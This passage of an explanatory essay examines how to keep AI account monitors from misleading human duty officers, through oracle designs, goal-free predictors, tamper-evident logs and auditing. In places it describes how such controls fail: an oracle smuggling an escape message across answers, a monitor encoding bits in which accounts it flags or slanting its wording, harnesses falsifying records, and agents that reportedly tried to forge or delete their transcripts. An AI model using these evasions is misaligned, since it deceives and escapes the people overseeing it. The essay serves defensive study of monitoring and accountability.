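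A second language model could restate each alert in plain, standard sentences, but doing this neutrally is hard. The rewriter would need the account's records as well as the alert to turn "complaints have tripled" into "three complaints this month, one last month". It could also use the records to restore facts that the monitor omitted, but it would have to decide which omissions matter, and the company would depend on its judgment. The company could at least test the rewriter by giving it two alerts about the same account, slanted in opposite directions. If officers still respond differently to the rewritten versions, some of the slant has survived.

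### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, analysed output limits for question-answering oracles. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one answer that would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to its release. People could draw up the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

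Limiting answers to a list protects a gatekeeper better than it protects the duty officer's customers. The gatekeeper can keep every dangerous answer off the list, but a monitor's list has to include "abusive", the answer that would harm an innocent customer.

Harmless answers can also add up to a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can only verify the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a message that frees both oracles. For the same reason, a single oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, not on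 a series of answers.

An account monitor would have trouble meeting this condition. If it flags ten of 1,000 accounts each night, it chooses among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists, so each list can carry about 78 bits, even though each account gets a single bit. The company may not learn for months which flags were right, and by then the monitor will have sent many more lists.

The oracle's answer can also change the outcome that determines its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would get the highest reward if nobody heard it still gets the highest reward when people do. Asking which stock will do best may fail this test, since investors may buy the stock the oracle names.

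A fraud warning can prevent the theft it predicts. Suppose the company asks which account will steal the most next month and rewards the oracle if the account it names turns out to be the worst. If the oracle names the right account, the officer suspends that account, which then steals nothing, and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle would do better to name an account that the officer is unlikely to suspend.

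When an oracle's answers are hard to score, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding it by comparison. To learn which research project is most promising, people could fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in quality. The company could adapt this by mixing flagged accounts with random ones, without labels, and having reviewers judge them all from the records. It would then reward the monitor for the extra abuse that reviewers found among the flagged accounts. Reviewers would never see the monitor's wording, so it could not sway them, but the monitor could still learn to choose accounts that look guilty.

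### Reports that a program can check

A monitor doesn't need to persuade anyone of a claim that software can check. If it claims that an account shares a payment card with a banned account, a program can compare the card numbers and discard the alert if they differ. A monitor that looks for security flaws could submit an input that supposedly makes a program reveal a password, and the company could run the program on that input. A proof checker can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, even if the person reading the proof could never have found it.

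Such checks stop the monitor from inventing evidence, and the officer doesn't have to weigh its arguments for the claims that the checks cover. But someone still has to decide what to check and what to do about a positive result. A program can confirm that a customer complained of being cheated, but not that the complaint is true. In the suspension example, a program would have confirmed the shared address or payment card behind all 600 of the supplier's flags, although half of those accounts were innocent. Relatives share cards, so someone has to judge whether a shared card justifies a suspension.

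If the check takes little work, the company can run it on all 50,000 accounts, so the monitor no longer chooses which cases are checked. This is not possible when finding the evidence takes much more work than checking it. The accounts form about 1.25 billion pairs, and many more chains of six accounts through which stolen money might pass. A program can quickly confirm a chain that the monitor reports, but it would have to repeat the search to detect whether the monitor had found another chain and not reported it.

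### The counterfactual oracle

Limits on output restrict what a monitor can do to get a decision it favours. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to ensure that the monitor gains nothing from the decision, by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads.

Suppose the company asks the oracle, for each account, how likely a bank is to confirm fraud by the account's owner within 90 days. The oracle answers with a probability, and a random draw hides 1% of the answers. If an answer is not hidden, the company ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero before the officer reads it. If an answer is hidden, no person ever sees it. Software stores the number, waits 90 days, and rewards the oracle according to how close the number was to the outcome. Out of 10,000 answers, the officer reads about 9,900 and the software scores about 100.

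The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *F* is what happened: 1 for a confirmed fraud and 0 for none. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the best score when it reports its true estimate. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

If the oracle assigns an account a 30% probability of being fraudulent, answering 0.3 gives it an expected score of −0.21 when the draw hides the answer. Exaggerating to 0.5, the officer's threshold for suspension, lowers that score to −0.25. The exaggerated answer would get the account suspended whenever the officer read it, but the oracle receives no reward in those cases. Because it must answer before the draw, its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody would read the reply.

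The incentive for honesty is weak, however. Exaggerating lowers the oracle's reward by 0.04 when its answer is hidden, which happens once in 100 reports, so the average loss is 0.0004 per report. If another part of its training gave it more than about 0.0004 per suspension on the same scale, exaggerating would increase its expected reward. The company could make the scored rewards larger, but it would still have to find and remove any reward for suspensions. The design also gives the supplier no reason to stop tuning the monitor if the supplier still earns a fee for each suspension.

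The company can also use the scored answers to estimate accuracy, but 100 cases give only a rough estimate. If 30% of the accounts in the hidden reports proved fraudulent, the true rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Hiding 10% of the answers would give 1,000 scored cases and a margin of about three points, but the company would then leave about 300 fraudulent accounts, instead of about 30, alone for 90 days with the warnings about them unread.

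Armstrong and O'Rourke set two further conditions that matter for a monitor. One is that the scoring software must be able to observe the outcome even though nobody acts on the report. In their example, an oracle predicts whether a medical treatment will work. It has a reason to predict correctly only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. A bank's confirmation of fraud meets this condition fairly well, although banks miss some frauds. It may never become clear whether a message was a threat or a joke, so the software could not score that answer.

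People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. Otherwise the first oracle may base its prediction on a world in which people read the second one's answer. A monitor that reviews every account every night would break this rule the next night, so the company would have to exclude any account whose answer was hidden from monitoring for the full 90 days.

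If the company asks the question about every account, the oracle does not choose which accounts come up. If a monitor instead chose which accounts to report, and the company then hid 1% of those reports, the scoring would not cover the accounts the monitor never mentioned.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a simple neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its normal profit. When investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a normal profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if its published forecast was 6.

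The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting what would have happened without publication. Rewarding an oracle for accurate published forecasts would be worse. By the same formula, a published forecast of 10.5 for that company would come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The oracle would therefore learn to raise the company's profit by 75%.

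A monitor's warnings usually help prevent what they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want self-negating prophecies, warnings that prove false because people act on them. If the officer suspends an account in time, the predicted fraud never happens, so a monitor scored on what happened after its published warnings would lose reward for its most useful ones. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem. It estimates the chance of fraud if nobody intervenes, which is much of what the officer wants to know, but it does not tell her whether a suspension would prevent the fraud or merely move it to a new account.

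The design fails when a warning is too serious to ignore even once. Suppose one report in 1,000 concerns a planned violent attack. If the company hides 100 reports, there is about a 90% chance that none concerns an attack, in which case the company learns nothing from the scores about the warnings that matter most. In the other 10% of cases, the company has hidden a warning of an attack from everyone who could have prevented it.

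*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that hides the oracle's warnings only in the world model it uses to plan its answers, so people can read every real warning. But this design doesn't by itself provide real cases for testing the forecasts, and the company would have to trust the oracle's model of what happens when nobody reads its warnings.

### Predictors without goals

The counterfactual oracle still seeks a reward, but it is designed so that steering people won't increase that reward. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to train a predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this proposal "Scientist AI". It would learn to explain data and estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of learning to imitate people or win their approval. *The Case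 for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build it, argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

The predictor would treat most text as evidence that someone made a claim. If a customer wrote that an account cheated her, it would estimate the probability that the account did, along with other explanations for the complaint, such as a grudge. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, so it could not pursue a plan across many answers. It would be trained on a fixed body of data, with no reward for what happened after people read its answers.

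Bengio and colleagues worry that a system aiming at long-term accuracy might use its answers to make the world more predictable. They suggest asking it to respond on the assumption that its answer will have no effect, perhaps because someone will delete it immediately. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, except that nobody has to hide any real answers. A second copy of the system would then judge whether releasing the answer could do harm.

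A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead lets the predictor forecast the effects of releasing its own answers, while separate software decides whether to release them. Sometimes several answers would each come true if released. For example, if the officer always did what the system predicted, either "she will suspend this account" or "she will not" would be correct. The software must then choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. Asking an account monitor about abuse would be simpler than asking it about the officer's decision.

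The paper's central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training. Roughly, if two futures fit the past equally well, training must not favour a predictor for bringing about one of them. In one example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and published forecasts affect the odds of each step. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot push the number toward +5 from both above and below. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still push the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

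They also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. People first specify a harm and a limit on how much the system may add to its probability. A predictor is dangerous if it would exceed the limit despite a guardrail, which is software that withholds any answer the predictor itself considers too risky. Now imagine all the predictors that training could start from, grouped by how far their answers depart from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply a group's share. At every stage of training,

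P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors could refute a claim that *R* is small, but an unsuccessful search could not prove it.

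The argument is much weaker for the duty officer's monitor, because one wrong answer is enough to get a shopkeeper suspended. With the same illustrative figure, 1% of predictors would make that error without needing to coordinate. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes and deliberate misuse by people from their guarantee. The guarantee is better suited to large schemes, such as a monitor protecting a fraud ring by misjudging hundreds of the ring's accounts.

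Their guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. For a monitor, withholding a warning can let a fraud continue, and they acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis. Bengio claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a system of this kind may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Even if he is right, the officer could wrongly take its silence as reassurance.

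LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a predictor with no goals as ideal for monitoring other AI systems. It would estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability were too high, so no one would have to be persuaded in each case. But people would still have to define harm and set the threshold, and the predictor's lack of goals would not stop it from applying a bad definition.

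Critics doubt that the design would work even as a scientific tool. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a system without goals could still give unsafe advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building a dangerous AI agent. The post also argues that nobody can learn causes from observation without either acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The objection about causes is less serious for detecting abuse, where a reliable correlation may be enough, than for predicting whether a suspension would stop the abuse.

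The proposal also lacks a full-scale test. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the idea would need more computing power and engineers. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the largest ones would cost billions. Wiblin notes that critics worry the proposal might arrive too late to matter. Bengio also hopes to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal. A company that did this with a monitor would again give it a stake in the outcome, although the goal would at least be explicit.

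### What an officer can do with one bit

Both kinds of design can leave the officer with only a label, a probability or a single bit to read. That may be enough if the monitor is honest and accurate. But she cannot tell from one bit whether the monitor is right, and knowing that it has no incentive to mislead her doesn't help her find its unintentional mistakes.

Suppose the monitor flags 500 accounts, of which 400 are abusive and 100 are innocent. If the officer sees only the flags, each account is 80% likely to be abusive, so she suspends them all, including the 100 innocent ones. If she could also see the evidence, she might discover that 60 of the innocent owners had merely shared a card with a relative, and she would wrongly suspend only 40. If the evidence came with persuasive text that led her to suspend 25 of those 60 anyway, she would wrongly suspend 65. That is still fewer than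 100, so in this example removing the evidence harms more innocent customers than the persuasion does.

The company could use an alert that falls between a bare flag and an essay. It would point to the records behind it, such as a card number, a transfer or a few messages, without arguing from them. Ordinary software could show the account's full history next to these records, so that the monitor didn't choose everything the officer saw. She would need more time for each case than with a bare flag, but she could give reasons for disagreeing with the monitor.

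The predictor in the 2026 version of Scientist AI could similarly list, alongside its answer, the intermediate statements it relied on, each with a probability that entered into the calculation. A reader could question any of them. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. A longer explanation would also give a flawed monitor more ways to influence its reader.

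Reasons matter to the customer as well. A shopkeeper who learns that a monitor flagged him because of a shared payment card can explain that the card belongs to his brother. If he learns only that he was flagged, he has nothing specific to respond to. Where privacy rules keep the officer from seeing the records, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the shopkeeper may be the only person who can show her that the monitor was wrong.

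## Transparency logs of what monitors tell people

If the shopkeeper disputes his suspension, he may want proof of what the monitor reported to the officer. A printout of the alert proves very little if the company could have edited its records after he complained. A transparency log is an append-only record designed to let outsiders detect later changes or deletions. It doesn't limit what the monitor reports, so it can expose the influence channel but not block it.

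### How a log makes changes detectable

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new alert and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(alertᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

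Rewriting alert 412 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of a later fingerprint can detect the change. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces this technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Checking one alert against a long chain takes many steps, so most modern logs use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four alerts with fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄,

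root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) ).

To prove that the third alert is in the log, the company gives the shopkeeper *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). He computes *h*₃ from the alert, combines it with the other two, and compares the result with the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it takes only ten fingerprints for a log of 1,000 alerts and 20 for a log of a million.

The log's operator periodically signs the current root and the number of entries, which together form a checkpoint. A consistency proof, another short list of fingerprints, shows that Tuesday's log still contains every entry covered by Monday's checkpoint, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

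A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one with the real alerts for the shopkeeper and one with milder alerts for the auditors. Each would pass these checks on its own. Outside witnesses make this much harder. A witness is an organisation that keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept only checkpoints that at least three have signed. Any two groups of three share a member, so the operator could show two readers conflicting logs only if at least one witness broke the rule.

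Some designers publish checkpoints on a public blockchain instead. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on simulated AI agents. Recording added a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. An ordinary company could therefore afford to log every alert, with or without a blockchain. The checks caught every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting history that the researchers introduced. The researchers consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on an intermediary they both trust.

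### Certificate Transparency

Websites already depend on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches that the server is the bank's. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates issued in their name.

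The system gives CAs a strong reason to log what they issue. As *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains, the CA sends the details of a planned certificate to several logs, receives a signed receipt from each, and puts the receipts into the certificate. Browsers won't load a site whose certificate has too few receipts. A company could apply the same rule to its monitor by having the officer's software display only alerts that carry a receipt from the log.

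A logged certificate can still be wrong. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) stresses that the logs are meant to reveal bad certificates after they are issued, not to prevent them. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them.

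Few companies were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which runs one of the services that monitor the logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Cloudflare said it missed them because its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, it received too many alerts to review by hand, and it had not turned alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy. It also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Fina had revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

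Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its lookup service, unlike browsers, do not require a log receipt. Those programs would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

An auditor of alerts has a harder job than Cloudflare had. Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a bad entry as soon as it looks at it. Nobody has a similar list of correct alerts. The shopkeeper comes closest, because he knows what he did with his own account, but he can help only if the company lets him see the alert.

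### Logging secret decisions

The company cannot publish its alerts the way certificate authorities publish certificates, because the alerts contain private information and a fraudster could read them to find out whether he was under suspicion. American courts face the same conflict when they order technology companies to hand over a suspect's data. Judges usually seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the suspect. Many seals meant to be temporary become permanent because the courts forget about them.

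In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a public log for sealed court orders. Their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, called it AUDIT. They started from a proposal by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, to publish a cover sheet with basic facts about each order. They wanted to give the public more assurance than his proposal would, while revealing less.

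Their log holds cryptographic commitments instead of the orders themselves. A commitment is like a fingerprint, except that its author mixes a secret random number into the text. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short text such as "account 412: fraud", compute its fingerprint and check whether it was in the log. The author can later open the commitment by revealing the text and the number, but cannot substitute a different text. When a judge issues an order, she posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. From that date, anyone can ask her to open the commitment.

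The police then post a commitment to their request for data, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which shows mathematically that the request matches a judge's order and reveals nothing else about the request or the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. These checks might have stopped a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest, because the prosecutor could not have produced a valid argument without a real order.

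The courts would also publish totals, such as the number of orders for Google's data, without revealing any one judge's figure. A judge who had issued seven orders would split that number into twelve random-looking shares that add up to seven, and send one share to each of twelve appeals courts. The twelve courts would compute the national total together. No court could work out her figure unless all twelve pooled their shares. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of this calculation took less than 20 seconds. More complicated statistics, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes.

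No court appears to have adopted the system. The cryptography was fast enough for the courts, so speed was probably not the obstacle. Where courts have become more open about surveillance, journalists and lawyers have usually had to sue or negotiate for it. The federal court in Seattle agreed to new filing procedures after a newspaper petitioned it, according to PogoWasRight's *Victory: Federal Court in Seattle Will Begin Disclosing Surveillance Records*. A similar effort in Washington, D.C., took nine years, according to the Reporters Committee's *Federal court issues win for public access*, and an appeals court had to rule that the staff time needed to release records did not justify keeping them secret. Pfefferkorn (2019), one of two petitioners in northern California, reported in *Court Denies Petition to Unseal Its Perma-Sealed Surveillance Docket* that their petition ended after 32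 months without the release of a single page.

A private company could adopt the design more easily. It could post a commitment to each alert and to the account records behind it, and open both if the customer appealed. The customer would then know that nobody had rewritten the alert or the evidence after the appeal. The company could also use a zero-knowledge argument to show the public that every suspension followed an alert and an officer's approval, but not that the alerts were accurate, because the argument concerns only how the hidden records relate to one another.

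Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that the log matches what happened. If the police send a company a different request from the one they logged, the company can report them. But if the police and the company work together, they can post nothing, or a consistent series of lies, and nobody who reads the log will notice.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if nobody has left out an entry that belongs there. Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses protect integrity. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that these tools cannot establish completeness when the party under audit writes the log.

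The proof compares two possible cases. Suppose the company claims that every alert sent in March included the account's full history, and its log contains 1,000 alerts that all do. In the first case, the monitor sent only those alerts. In the second, it also sent one alert without the history, and the company left that alert out of the log. The entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second case and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so she can only conclude that she cannot tell whether it is true.

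A log that a company keeps about itself is better evidence against the company than for it. Outside witnesses do not strengthen the company's case, because they sign checkpoints of whatever it submits. But one genuine log entry without a history is enough to prove the claim false.

Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party may omit events but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. Accountants have long checked for omissions by starting from outside documents, such as a customer's confirmation of a payment, and looking for the matching entry in the books. Zhao recommends a similar outside record for AI agents. In one constructed example, a signed log of an agent's emails passes every check but lists only three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor still cannot be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have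 used the same account, but without the gateway's record she would not have known that the email existed.

### A test with 28 false records

As evidence, Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on the harness, the software that runs an AI agent, passes its messages to and from the language model, and usually writes the only record of what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues made the harness of aider, a coding assistant, falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness also kept a hash chain over its record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it revealed none of the false records.

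That half of the result follows from how a hash chain works, since the harness computed the fingerprints after it had falsified the text. For the other half, the researchers made the harness send all its traffic with the model through a separate program, which kept its own ledger that the harness could not write to. Comparing the two records in both directions revealed all 28. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a change.

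These cases were easy because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the researchers applied only the exceptions they had named in advance.

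The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. When the model sent several commands in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 runs, and in each case the record looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 harnesses and related frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

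People and language models were much worse than the comparison at finding alterations by reading. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. One language model did somewhat better, flagging 49% and 5%. An auditor who reads only the company's account of an alert should therefore not expect to notice if something is missing.

The company could use this method on its monitor by having one team run the monitor and another run the gateway that carries alerts to the officer. If the gateway recorded 1,000 alerts and the monitor's log held 999, somebody would have to explain the difference. It is harder to detect when the monitor finds fraud in an account and sends no alert, because nothing passes through the gateway and both records agree.

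One remedy is to require the monitor to log an entry for every account, recording "no action" or a risk score even when it sends nothing. Based on the storage and computing time that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, entries for all 50,000 accounts would take about 26 megabytes and a few seconds of computing. Auditors could then sample the accounts for which the monitor sent nothing. But if there were 49,000 of these and the monitor had shielded 50 fraudulent accounts among them, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 40% chance of including even one. At ten minutes per account, reviewing that sample would take 83 hours.

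### Recording alerts and approvals

Several designs from 2026 record both what AI agents send and what people approve. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes fingerprinting agents' messages to people, requests for approval and the decisions that follow, then publishing the fingerprints where neither the agents nor their operator could change them. He was responding to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Investigators found that some agents had tried to forge, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts. Brömme has not tested his design, and he notes that a compromised system could withhold the real message and publish the fingerprint of a harmless substitute.

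Bindschaedler and colleagues would store the approver's identity, the time and the exact prompt she saw. Without the prompt, an auditor would know that the officer approved a suspension but could not investigate what persuaded her. They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system, which covers whole runs of an agent, has a related weakness, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

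Two other designs have someone else do the recording. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for what arrived and publishes it, encrypted, in a log with outside witnesses. For the account monitor, the receiver would be the software on the officer's desk, which could sign a receipt for every alert it displayed. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at points that an agent cannot avoid, such as each call to a model or tool, and numbers the entries on each route. If entry 17 is missing between 16 and 18, somebody has removed it. Neither design covers a message that takes another route, such as a chat message to the officer's phone.

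Approvals need similar care. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm claims that a person approves every outgoing email. The agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the claim is false. The duty officer's approval should likewise be kept in a record that the monitor cannot write, and it should name the account, the length of the suspension and the alert she relied on. Otherwise someone could use her approval of a one-day suspension to support a permanent one. Zhao points out that even a perfect record of an approval does not show what the person understood when she gave it, and that applies to the duty officer too.

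### What a sample of alerts can reveal

A log helps most against a supplier that lies about its monitor's rule. Suppose the supplier tells the officer that 90% of flagged accounts are abusive, but the monitor flags all 1,000 accounts and only 300 are abusive. The accounts reach her a few at a time among many others, so she does not notice that every one is flagged. She trusts the figure and suspends them all, including 700 innocent ones.

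Anyone who knew that only 300 accounts were abusive could expose the supplier by counting the flags in the log, since 1,000 flags could then be at most 30% accurate. If nobody knows the number of abusive accounts, auditors can draw 20 flags at random and investigate them. They should find about 18 correct if the supplier is honest, but will find about six in this case. If they raise the alarm whenever 14 or fewer are correct, they will wrongly accuse an honest supplier in about 1% of audits and fail to catch this one in fewer than 1 in 20,000.

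Smaller lies take more work. Let *p*₀ be the accuracy that the supplier promises and *p*₁ the true accuracy. If the auditors accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest supplier and want an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one, they need roughly

*n* = [ (1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

verified cases. For a promise of 90% and a true accuracy of 85%, this is about 250, or 42 hours of work at ten minutes a case. To tell 89% from 90%, they would need about 5,700 cases, far more than there are flags in a batch of 1,000. The supplier could therefore exaggerate slightly for a long time, although each exaggeration would affect few customers.

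The supplier can get at most 600 suspensions, 300 of them wrongful, from a rational officer who knows its rule. By exposing a false rule, auditing can therefore cut the company's wrongful suspensions from 700 to 300 or fewer. It cannot remove the remaining 300 if the supplier publishes a rule that produces them and follows it exactly.

### When the truth is hard to establish

These sample sizes assume that auditors can find out whether each account was abusive, and with an ambiguous message they may never know. The evidence may also disappear. A company that deletes customers' messages after 30 days cannot audit an alert from the previous quarter, even if its log of alerts is perfect. A commitment to the evidence would not help, because people can use it only to verify a copy that still exists.

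Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that a false record of an organisation's decision can pass every mechanical check, because software can check whether the required fields are filled in but not whether the entries are true. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who said such record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

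Slanted wording is also hard to detect, because each alert may be true and reasonable on its own. An auditor would find nothing wrong with an alert that opened with a shopkeeper's links to a known fraudster, or one that opened with an owner's long, clean history. She could detect a pattern only by comparing many alerts. Suppose alerts about similar accounts open with the most damaging fact half the time, but alerts about 40 competitors of one favoured shop do so 32 times. Chance alone would produce 32 or more only about once in 11,000 trials. But to find the pattern, the auditor has to think of grouping that shop's competitors together. If she tried 1,000 groupings, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious by accident would be roughly 9%, so she would need to confirm the pattern on new alerts.

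To detect omissions, the auditor also needs each account's history as it stood when the monitor wrote the alert, because the account's record changes afterwards.

The auditor can also be persuaded by the alerts she is supposed to judge. Dai and colleagues found something similar in language models that read agents' records. When they asked one model only what had happened in the 14 runs with a fabricated sentence, it repeated the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. In other tests, the models overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor could protect herself by forming her own opinion of each account from its records before she reads the alert. This takes longer than checking whether the alert sounds plausible,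 so a busy auditor may skip it.

### Deterrence and delay

An audit next month cannot help a shopkeeper whose business fails this week. But the prospect of an audit can discourage slanted alerts when whoever controls the monitor has enough to lose. A certificate authority, for example, depends on browsers and operating systems to trust its certificates. Microsoft began blocking Fina's unauthorised certificates within a day of hearing from Cloudflare.

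Suppose the supplier earns $10 per suspension and can gain 400 extra suspensions a month, worth $4,000, by lying about its rule. The company audits one month in ten and always catches the lie in those months. If the supplier only has to repay the extra fees for the audited month, lying costs it $400 a month on average and still brings in $4,000. The penalty has to exceed $40,000 before honesty is more profitable. Losing the contract might be enough, unless the supplier knows the company can't replace it.

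Brandes quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which the actor has to explain himself to others who can pass judgement, and "may face consequences". A log can supply the material for an explanation, but someone else must have the power to impose consequences. Frankle and colleagues likewise leave punishment to the legal system. If the company wants more suspensions, and its auditors report to the manager who set that target, a well-kept log may change nothing.

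A monitor that is a language model has no salary or reputation to lose, so the threat of an audit can deter it only if it can anticipate the audit and has some goal that the result would affect. The company can retrain the monitor after finding slanted alerts, but that corrects it rather than deterring it. Retraining also penalises only the slant that auditors detect. If they repeatedly miss one kind, such as a selective choice of facts, retraining may leave it in place or even favour it.

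A log could be counterproductive because the officer has something to lose. If she rejects a flag and the account later turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows that she overruled a correct warning, whereas if she approves a mistaken flag, she can say she followed the monitor. She may therefore approve more flags once she knows the company records her decisions, which would increase the monitor's influence over her. The company could reduce this risk by auditing her approvals as closely as her rejections and holding her equally responsible for both kinds of mistake.

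## Adversarial review of a monitor's recommendations

Adversarial review happens before the duty officer acts, unlike an audit of the log. A second party, human or AI, argues against the monitor's recommendation, and the officer decides after hearing both sides. If the reviewer shows her what a slanted alert left out, she can allow for the slant before it does harm.

### Why opposed advisers reveal more

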